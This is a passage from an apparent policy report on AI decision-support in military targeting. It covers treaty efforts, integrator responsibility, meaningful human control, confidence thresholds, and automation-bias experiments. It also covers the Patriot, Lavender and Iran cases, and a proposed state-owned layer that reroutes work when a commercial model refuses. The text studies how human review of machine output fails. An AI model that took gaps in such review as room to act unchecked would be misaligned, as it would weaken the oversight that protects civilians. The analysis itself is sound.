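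The second ban would be easier to apply than a rule about "appropriate" judgment. It would prohibit a drone that searches a street for fighters and shoots them by itself, but could still allow a gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles. The treaty would not cover the target list in the clinic example. The Red Cross deals with decision-support software separately, urging armed forces to use it to aid human judgment, not replace it.

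The United States launched the voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 governments later endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. Endorsing governments agree to test these systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train users to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. The declaration has no inspections or penalties. Voluntary texts are also easy to rewrite. The first version of the declaration called for human control of actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the revised version of November 2023 left this out.

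The other effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries supported a "Blueprint for Action" that covers decision support as well as weapons and calls for human control over nuclear decisions. China did not sign. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. China and the United States declined.

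| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach target-list software? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument from the Geneva talks | Undecided | Probably not |
| Treaty proposed by the Red Cross | Would bind states that join | No |
| 2023 political declaration | None | Yes |
| REAIM documents | None | Yes |
| US defense act for fiscal year 2026, section 1533 | Binds the Pentagon | Yes, for systems with enough users |

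The current international texts that cover decision support are not binding, and the treaty under discussion would probably exclude decision support. Binding rules for software such as Maven are more likely to come from a national law.

### Slow drafting

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, summed up one objection when he said after the Geneva talks that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). Governments took 12 years to get from their first meeting to an agreement to draft. Congress is quicker but still slower than the technology. It gave the Pentagon about two years to assess its major AI systems, while Hegseth's January memo gives the AI office 30 days from a new model's public release to bring it in. The Pentagon could adopt and replace many models before the first assessment is due.

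A slow process can also leave a mistaken law in force. If Congress required a person to approve each shot by a ship's defensive gun, repealing the rule after the first swarm attack might take months.

Supporters reply that lawmakers can write rules about tasks instead of particular models. A duty to confirm a target with a recent, independent source would make as much sense for next year's software as for this year's. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules should expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to review them, and that the Pentagon should be able to depart from some requirements when it has good reason. These are sensible answers for national law, where Congress passes a defense act every year. They help less with a treaty, because countries that reopened one would again have the problem of reaching consensus.

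### Checking software

Verification is a harder problem for a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles or take samples at a chemical plant, but autonomy may be a software setting. Two drones can have the same body, camera and warhead, even if only one waits for an operator's approval before it fires. The damage from a strike doesn't show whether a person approved it. An update could remove the approval step the day after an inspection. Armed forces also have good reason to hide their code, since a rival could use it to learn how to jam or deceive the weapon.

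The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Suppose a state's drone hits a truck. The operators save the video and the record of the approval in a file, and a program computes a hash, a short string that would change if anyone altered the file. The state sends an international body only the hash, which reveals nothing about the operation. If another government later claims no person approved the strike, inspectors can ask for the file, compute the hash again and check whether it matches the one the state sent.

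A match would prove that nobody had altered the file since the state submitted the hash, but not that the operator had looked at the video or that a person rather than a script had sent the approval. The state could also leave some strikes out of the system. The method therefore makes it harder to invent an excuse afterwards, but it cannot reveal every violation.

Some treaties work without inspectors. The protocol that bans blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, yet no army has made such lasers a regular weapon. But the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly ran a huge biological weapons program anyway. States have more reason to cheat when the banned weapon is very useful, and autonomy is likely to be more useful than a blinding laser.

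National law largely avoids the difficulty of persuading a rival to open its computers. Congress can question officials under oath, send its auditors to inspect a program and order the Pentagon to keep logs. But oversight still needs people to do the checking, so the proposed cuts to the testing office matter.

### Rivals who do not sign

The remaining objection is that limits would restrain only the countries that obey them. In Geneva, Russia and the United States both opposed a binding mandate. A country whose drones wait for approval may lose them to an enemy whose drones fire at once. In a related example, Michael told the Senate that a space-based interceptor might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys.

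Campaigners answer that willing states can go first and put pressure on the others, as they did with landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel mines, but it still greatly reduced the trade in mines and the number of countries that make them. The example also supports the other side, because after the ban had held for many years, five European countries that border Russia left the treaty in 2025 and early 2026. They felt threatened and wanted mines for their defense.

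A better reply is that many of the proposed limits would hardly weaken a military in combat. The House bill already exempts missile defense, which covers Michael's interceptor. Testing software, recording its mistakes and checking the age of a target record also help the side that does them, because a missile fired at a clinic can't be used against an ammunition store. Even rivals can sometimes agree on a narrow limit. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither government had to let the other verify compliance.

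## The view that designers and integrators carry the responsibility

Supporters of a fourth view hold that the people who design a military AI system and fit it into a headquarters make the decisive choices long before a strike, and should carry much of the responsibility for the result. These people may work for the developer, the integrator or a military office. A law that requires a recent source for every target, for example, has no effect on a strike until someone builds it into the software or the staff's procedures.

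In the clinic example, people had made several such choices before the analyst's request. They had decided which databases to load, whether to include the date of each record, and the lowest score at which a building appears on the list. They had also decided whether old records would stay on the list until an analyst removed them or stay off it until an analyst added them. They had laid out the screen, perhaps with "93 percent" in large type and the age of the record two clicks away. The officer who approved the strike made none of these choices and might not have known about them.

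The software's layout matters even if a person makes the whole decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, warns that how software frames and presents a recommendation can lead people to accept it too readily.

The general idea has official support. GC REAIM, a global commission that the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023, titled its report *Responsible by Design* (2025). The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the report's core idea as building in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage of development. The final document of the 2026 summit in A Coruña, published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, takes note of this emphasis.

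### The case against last-minute overrides

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, goes further in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He claims that late human overrides in combat are the "least trustworthy and effective way" to fix an algorithm's errors.

Santoro's main example is a soldier or drone operator who spots a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one, with few other details. The van could be carrying explosives or bread, and the observer has to judge by how it moves, when it travels and whether it passes near known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, contrary to the usual view that only a person on the spot can weigh them. If the cues are not that regular, he argues, the person is relying on intuition while tired and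 under stress.

Someone also has to balance two errors, letting a bomb through and killing the people in a harmless van. With the same evidence, making one less likely makes the other more likely. Santoro wants officials and commanders to set this balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because soldiers under pressure cannot do so consistently. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a change in the pattern of attacks, and step in. He considers this compatible with the flexible wording on human judgment in Directive 3000.09.

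Santoro argues from the conditions of combat and reports no test of human overrides. His claim is most convincing when an operator has only seconds and no more information than the system. A crew with live video of patients at the clinic door has better information than the software, and a staff planning a strike for next week has time to call the charity. His argument therefore counts against relying on a last-second veto, but much less against a careful review of a planned target. Watching for unusual patterns would also miss the clinic, because one wrong building among hundreds hardly changes a pattern. Training may also make a difference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with West Point cadets, suggests that their training makes them more likely to use AI advice appropriately.

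### The people between developers and users

In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue that debates about military AI focus on developers and users and neglect the integrators between them. They studied AI that helps governments decide whether to go to war, for example by interpreting a neighbor's troop movements. Their study does not cover single strikes, but many of the problems they describe could also arise with targeting software.

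Integrators include project managers, interface experts, security specialists and lawyers. They fit the AI into existing technology and into the way a staff already makes decisions. They also tell developers how the military will use the product, and teach users what its output means. Developers often know little about military affairs, while the politicians, officers and analysts who use the system often have little technical training. Nobody notices integrators when they do their job well. People also overlook them when something goes wrong, because the blame commonly falls on "design faults" or "user error", as Müller and colleagues observed in a 2025 draft of the study.

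One of their examples involves no AI. In 2025, senior US officials discussed an upcoming attack in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. One official's phone had saved a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. The app's encryption worked and nobody had hacked it, but no integrator had checked whether ordinary phones were suitable for such a discussion.

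With AI, more can go wrong between the two groups. Developers may know that a language model tends to give confident wrong answers when it should indicate uncertainty, but a general may never hear about it. A developer may update the model without knowing which of the military's checks depend on the old version. Users may also prefer a simpler tool than they need. When the US military tested planning software in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer method. A single confidence score is similarly convenient, but it doesn't show how old the evidence is.

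In the clinic case, the database managers know that the records go out of date. The developer has never seen the database, and the analyst assumes that the software checks the dates. Nobody checks them, and only someone who talks to all three is likely to discover this.

Müller and colleagues give integrators ten groups of questions, beginning with whether anyone should use AI for the task at all and ending with how to shut it down in an emergency. If a government wanted to use an off-the-shelf language model for advice on going to war, its integrators might log all inputs and outputs, require several people to verify the advice independently before any attack, and build a central off switch. But they should avoid safeguards so cumbersome that a powerful user bypasses them.

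A large part of the problem is that integrators have limited power. A minister or general can overrule them, and an outside consultant who objects may lose the job. The researchers therefore recommend mandatory training for integrators, contracts and status that reflect the role's importance to safety, and required discussions between integrators and senior users. They also recommend setting minimum standards that include rules on accountability, and involving integrators before anyone builds the model.

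The study relies on historical cases, a hypothetical example and the researchers' own experience, so it does not show how many errors better integration would prevent. Integrators of targeting software have an advantage over those in the study because their software's mistakes are easier to identify. Investigators can often establish that a building was a clinic, but nobody can replay a decision to start a war to see whether the AI gave good advice. Integrators can learn from targeting mistakes if the military investigates them.

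### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give a more exact meaning to the standard that treaty campaigners prefer. They propose two necessary conditions that engineers could design for, adapted from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

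The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. One can check this by imagining different facts. For example, the system should report children at the target if, and only if, there are children there. Good test results can hide a failure to track. One image program learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

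The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having decided to drink before driving. Similarly, someone can be responsible for a strike because of a choice made during design. Users must check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers must make that check possible.

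Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack, and a future autonomous weapon could in principle meet both. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought robots could not yet do so in unpredictable surroundings, where they would have to distinguish civilians from fighters. Having a person in the loop is also not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control. Nor does meeting the conditions make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control and is therefore guilty.

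### Applying the conditions to a confidence threshold

The minimum score for the target list looks like a technical setting, but it contains a moral judgment. A higher minimum spares some wrong buildings but gives up real targets, so whoever sets it has to decide how bad each error is. Suppose the scores are accurate and the staff strikes everything on the list. Striking a building is then worthwhile only if the expected gain from hitting a real target exceeds the expected harm from hitting a wrong one. The two are equal at this score:

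minimum score = harm of a wrong strike ÷ (harm of a wrong strike + loss from a missed target)

Setting the minimum at 90 percent therefore means counting a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a missed target, and setting it at 95 percent means counting it as 19 times as bad. An engineer who picks one of these numbers because the resulting list looks about the right length makes this judgment without noticing.

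A single minimum score for the whole campaign does badly on tracking. A wrong strike on an empty shed in the desert wastes a missile, but one in a town can kill a room full of patients, so the minimum should be higher in the town. The score also has to respond to the right facts. The clinic's score stayed high because the software, like the program that looked for snow, responded to the wrong thing. It would be better to lower the score as a record ages or send old records to an analyst.

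Tracing can fail even if everyone means well. Suppose the engineer knows how the software calculates its scores but believes that targets are the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but assumes that a score of 93 percent means someone has checked the building recently. Neither meets the tracing condition, because it requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case with programmers and commanders.

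One remedy is for a named officer to choose the minimum after seeing how many errors of each kind it would cause. The integrator would be responsible for reporting those error figures honestly and for building the system with the minimum the officer chose. This also answers the worry that engineers, like technology executives, have no democratic mandate to decide this. Heijnen and colleagues similarly warn against letting developers decide on their own how a moral value should affect a system.

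Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the theory has a problem because reasons often fail to show that one option is best, or even that two are equally good. If soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, for example, no formula can calculate the ideal balance between punishment and negotiation. The same problem arises when targeting software has to rank a bridge above a fuel depot or the depot above the bridge. Its designers can assign weights to speed, risk and military value, but the exact weights will be partly arbitrary. From an explanation such as "close to the front", the commander would learn what favors the bridge but not why it outranks the depot.

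Kozlovski suggests that software could flag such cases for a person, though it would be less useful if they came up often. That drawback seems acceptable at the top of a target list, where a commander who sees only a ranking may not realize that the first two entries are nearly tied and that there is a choice to make.

### Keeping the decision in state hands

The designers of the surrounding system can also limit how much depends on any one AI company. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes treating commercial models as replaceable parts. The models would summarize reports and suggest options, and a separate layer of state-owned software would control what happens to their output. The table lists the six things the state would control under this proposal, with invented examples from the clinic case.

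| What the state controls | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy: which outputs may inform which actions | A list entry can start a review but not an attack |
| Routing: which model or person gets each task | Old records go to an analyst |
| Versions: when to update, replace or restore a model | The staff keeps the old model until the new one passes its tests |
| Constraints: refusals, limits on use and rules for further review | The commander sets the minimum score |
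| Audit: logs and the origin of data | The log shows the age of the storehouse record |
| Action: final approval | An officer approves the strike |

If a supplier withdrew its model or the model refused a task, the layer would send the work to another model or switch to a simpler backup. This would ease the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because a company could keep its limits without being able to hold up an operation, and the Pentagon could change suppliers more easily. The design also bars a model's output from directly triggering an attack, so it is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows some autonomous weapons.

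Replacing a model is harder than the system's diagram may suggest. Wei and Shu want all models to deliver their output in a common format, but the same score can mean different things from different models. If 93 percent of the buildings that the old model scores at 93 percent are real targets, but only 80 percent of those the new model gives that score are, wrong entries rise from seven to 20 in every 100. The military would have to test the new model and adjust the minimum score before relying on it.

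Ownership of the layer also matters. If a contractor such as Palantir controlled it, the Pentagon could replace Claude but would still depend on one company for the thresholds, logs and screens. State ownership would not guarantee good guardrails, since a government can load an outdated database just as easily. The proposal is untested, and Wei and Shu withhold the inner workings of the design behind it, the Energetic Paradigm, as trade secrets.

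### Battles that designers did not foresee

One objection is that designers work months or years ahead and cannot know which storehouse will become a clinic. Santoro replies that the same is true of operators. If a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive operational data, a single exhausted person with seconds to decide will probably not do better, so rules agreed beforehand matter even more. But a person may notice that something is strange and hold fire, while a model may keep producing high confidence scores.

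Heijnen and colleagues have a more practical answer, which is to keep designing after the system enters service. They describe four linked cycles of governance, design, development and operation, in which experience from each can change the others. They also point to a step that debates often neglect, configuring the system for a particular mission. Designers then only have to predict which settings a commander is likely to need, rather than how the battle will go. At the base with the automatic guns, for instance, the staff could redraw the firing zone when traffic patterns change. They could also change the surroundings, such as by fencing off the zone.

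This is a good answer for changes that someone notices. But each adjustable setting is something else operators can get wrong under pressure, as the Patriot crew did when an order to ready the launchers caused them to fire. Feedback from operations may also come too late, since lessons from the first clinic can help protect only later ones.

### Responsibility shared among many people

The other objection is that if engineers, testers, buyers and commanders all share responsibility, each can blame the others. People do seem inclined to divide responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had a choice held themselves, the AI system and its developer jointly responsible.

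Santoro answers that people who share responsibility are not all responsible in the same way. Armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and he would extend this to the people who build and buy AI. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more to blame than one who followed sound procedures, and the same would be true of a purchasing officer who did not study the test results compared with one who did. Blaming the engineer would not excuse a commander who was also careless. Whether a court could hold a contractor's engineer liable is a separate question.

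Such distinctions are easier to apply if people know their duties before anything fails. In *Line of Effort 3*, the Government of Canada's defense policy requires everyone who develops, buys or uses AI to understand their role, responsibility and authority. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, from the engineering association IEEE, offers a way to work out who is responsible at each stage of a defense system's life.

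To satisfy the tracing condition, the person named as responsible also needs suitable training and a realistic chance to act. Kozlovski discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. Simply declaring the safety driver responsible would not meet the condition. Likewise, an officer who approves the minimum score for a target list must know how the software treats old records and have the authority to keep it out of use until someone fixes it.

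## Whether human approval catches machine errors

All four views rely on a person who can say no. How much protection this provides depends on how often that person notices that the machine is wrong.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contradictory information. For example, they might accept the clinic as a target because the software lists it, even though a recent photograph shows patients at the door. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something, such as a clinic next to a real storehouse, because the software didn't flag it.

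### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Airliners had automated advisers long before military headquarters did, so much of the early research concerns flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

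Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction in another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65 percent, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

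They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they guessed its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Knowing that the aid made mistakes was evidently not enough to make them check it. Students who felt they could leave responsibility for the task to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

Still, students who had the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it introduced but caused more of the ordinary ones. In targeting, such a total could mislead, because one wrong strike may matter more than several missed targets.

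Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of the students, who were working for course credit and whose errors couldn't hurt anyone. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

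Pilots can also misremember what they saw. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" signs they had expected but that had not been there. An officer could likewise give an investigator a sincere but false account of the evidence for a strike, which is a good reason to log what was on the screen.

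### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own forces or the enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was an AI system or a human analyst that had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

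People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people become overconfident about AI when they know a little about it, then recognize its limits as they learn more. These percentages measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them, since some who changed their answer were correcting a mistake. In the harder rounds, where participants could see less of the aircraft, they changed their answers about three percentage points more often.

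In May 2025, researchers repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Many of these rounds had correct advice, so the switching rate when the advice was wrong is a better measure. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that rate at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

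The cadets also responded to evidence about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it had not. The testing made almost no difference to how often the civilians changed theirs.

These results are encouraging for the Pentagon's view, but the participants were students on an introductory course who volunteered for a small bonus, not officers with experience of real targeting. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, before many people had used AI chatbots. The researchers think the academy's training explains the gap but say they cannot prove it.

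The machine's answers were also easier to check than a target list. Participants saw the aircraft and gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. An officer reviewing a list sees the machine's answer first and may never look at the images and messages behind it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect people to check less when software merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation.

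None of these experiments used a language model. Kane and Chaudhry worry that people may defer too much to such models because the models present targets in articulate prose with precise coordinates. That seems plausible, but an officer can also ask a language model how old a record is, which nobody could ask the aid in Skitka's experiment. Researchers need to test whether officers would ask and whether the model would answer correctly.

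### Trusting the machine too little

People also reject good advice from machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In the West Point study, cadets did not switch to the AI's correct answer in 44.4 percent of the rounds analyzed, and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the number of rounds suggests that they include people who had already answered correctly. Others may have been confident in their own judgment. The study's evidence that cadets reject good advice is therefore weaker than its evidence that they resist bad advice.

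Rejecting correct information from a machine can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment instead. A general instruction to distrust the machine would not have helped them.

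### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defense system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. These were two of only 11 engagements, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist with over 35 years of Patriot experience, led the Army's later efforts to help operators stay alert.

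On the night of March 22, a battery in Kuwait watching for Iraqi missiles shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing the pilot and the navigator. A symbol on the crew's screen had indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal to check whether the object was friendly, got no reply and fired. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide.

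People therefore checked and approved this shot. The check failed because the Tornado's identification system had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that could have served as a backup. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew also had a poor picture of the air traffic. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have.

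The crew followed the rules of engagement. Their training emphasized reacting quickly, firing early and trusting the system, and spent little time on false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it, but waiting would have been hard for people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

To prevent a repeat of the first accident, the Army kept launchers on standby, which contributed to the second. Radar interference created a false missile on the screen, and an order to make the launchers ready set off an automatic shot. The interceptor found nothing where the missile should have been and homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge, who had not aborted the shot. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them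 to do.

Hawley had warned about this way of using Patriot in a 1992 paper. The Army cut crews' training anyway and put less experienced people in charge of the system. He thinks Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army complacent. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even with someone at the controls. A US task force, quoted by MIT Technology Review, similarly found that operators had learned to trust the software and that the largely automatic procedures were suited to heavy missile attacks.

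Attention was part of the problem with Patriot. An Army general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An officer who reviews hundreds of machine-generated targets a day has the opposite problem of too many decisions. But in both jobs, the machine is usually right, and the person must notice the rare times it is wrong.

A more recent accident is hard to use as evidence because accounts differ on which weapon was involved. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15s, killing no one. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported that many suspected a Patriot battery, while unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot the planes down.

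### The dispute over Lavender

People disagree about whether Israeli reviewers spent even a minute on each target in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender rated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group. According to the report, Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew that about one name in ten was wrong.

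The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that a strike would comply with international law.

*What is Human in Judgment?* offers another explanation, based on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. It says that the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without records of who reviewed what.

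The explanations have different remedies. If reviewers had only 20 seconds per target, more staff or fewer targets would help. If commanders accepted a list on which one name in ten was wrong, even careful reviewers applying that standard would approve many wrong targets. More time would then help only if reviewers had separate evidence about each person and the authority to reject names.

### How fast targeting went in Iran

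AI can produce targets much faster than analysts could. According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one system could generate about 100 targets a day, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year. Several large numbers are in circulation for the US war with Iran in 2026, but they are counts of different things.

The best-known figure, 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran, counts targets that US forces hit. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) used it this way on March 5, when the total had passed 2,000. A Washington Post report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI Tool Claude Central to U.S. Campaign in Iran*, connected the first day's targets to Maven and Claude, citing three people familiar with the system. Later articles often present the figure as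 the number of targets that AI generated. The number of AI recommendations could have been much higher, since staffs normally reject some.

DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of "13,000 targets in 38 days". Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* refers to 13,000 airstrikes, which may not be quite the same, because a target can need more than one strike. The total averages about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as the average.

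The figure of 5,000 targets in a day has weaker support. Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an unnamed official in the same book, who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Five times 1,000 is 5,000, so the figure may have started as an estimate of what the system could do. It does not fit the reported number of strikes, since 5,000 a day for 38 days would be 190,000.

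| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours | Press reports in the first week of the war | Targets hit |
| 2,000 in 96 hours | A Pentagon official, in a sworn statement | Targets hit |
| 13,000 in 38 days | The Pentagon's AI chief | Targets, or strikes in some reports |
| 5,000 in a day | The book *Project Maven* | Probably capacity, not strikes |
| 20 staff instead of 2,000 | An assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 | Staff in a targeting cell |

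The sworn statement comes from a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centers. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the official credited xAI's chatbot, Grok, with a pivotal role. The Pentagon was trying to stop the lawsuit, so it had a reason to emphasize the chatbot's importance. Tech Brew applies the staffing figure to Iran, but CSIS traces it to exercises in which an Army corps with about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war.

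Accounts also differ on what Claude did. Kane and Chaudhry write that it helped generate and rank targets. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarized intelligence reports and that people still ran the targeting process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together but does not recommend targets directly. Even a tool that only summarizes reports can mislead an officer, for example by leaving out a report's date.

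These numbers don't show how long anyone spent on a target. According to Defense One, intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets before planners write the war plan, so they could have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. They would have had less time to review targets found during the war. Defense One argues that Maven allowed targeting to outpace human checks, and cites the Minab school strike. But a slow review could also have missed the mistake if everyone relied on the same outdated record.

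### How many errors get through

With a fixed number of reviewers, more recommendations leave less time to check each one. Suppose ten reviewers are on duty around the clock, which would take at least 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day. That is 14.4 minutes per recommendation if the software makes 1,000 a day, and 2.9 minutes if it makes 5,000.

Suppose 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. At 1,000 recommendations a day, 50 are wrong and 25 get through, while at 5,000 a day, 250 are wrong and 125 get through. This generously assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors with 2.9 minutes per recommendation as with 14.4. If they caught only a quarter at the faster pace, about 188 would get through. To keep 14.4 minutes for each of 5,000 recommendations, the staff would need 50 reviewers on duty instead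 of ten.

The assumption that reviewers catch half of the machine's errors is also uncertain, and the experiments suggest a wide range of catch rates. The table applies those rates to the same example.

| How often people follow wrong advice | Errors that pass at 1,000 a day | Errors that pass at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent, as Skitka's students did | 33 | 163 |
| 50 percent, as assumed above | 25 | 125 |
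| 18 percent, as the young civilians did | 9 | 46 |
| 8 percent, as the West Point cadets did | 4 | 21 |

The two lower rates are probably too low for real targeting. They count only people who changed their answer to match wrong advice, and leave out those who had already made the same mistake on their own. In all these experiments, the screen also showed evidence that the machine was wrong. The clinic's target file contained no such evidence, so reading it for longer would not have helped.

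Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If they wrongly rejected 5 percent of the 950 correct ones, they would lose about 48 real targets a day while preventing 25 wrong strikes. Nearly two in three rejections would be mistakes, and a commander who noticed this might start to overrule the reviewers.

Better software makes fewer errors, but it may also make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more mistakes from relying too much on automation when its accuracy was consistently high than when it varied. Suppose a new model cuts wrong recommendations from 50 to 10 in every 1,000, but reviewers who used to catch half of them now catch only a fifth. Eight errors would get through instead of 25. The new model would still be safer, but the number of uncaught errors would fall by a factor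 of about three, rather than the factor of five measured in testing.

### What has improved review

Telling people to check a machine's instructions has a poor record. In another experiment, Skitka's group had 144 students do the flying task, some alone and some in pairs. The researchers told some that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Requiring checks, showing the reminder and adding a second person each failed to reduce the number of wrong instructions that people followed.

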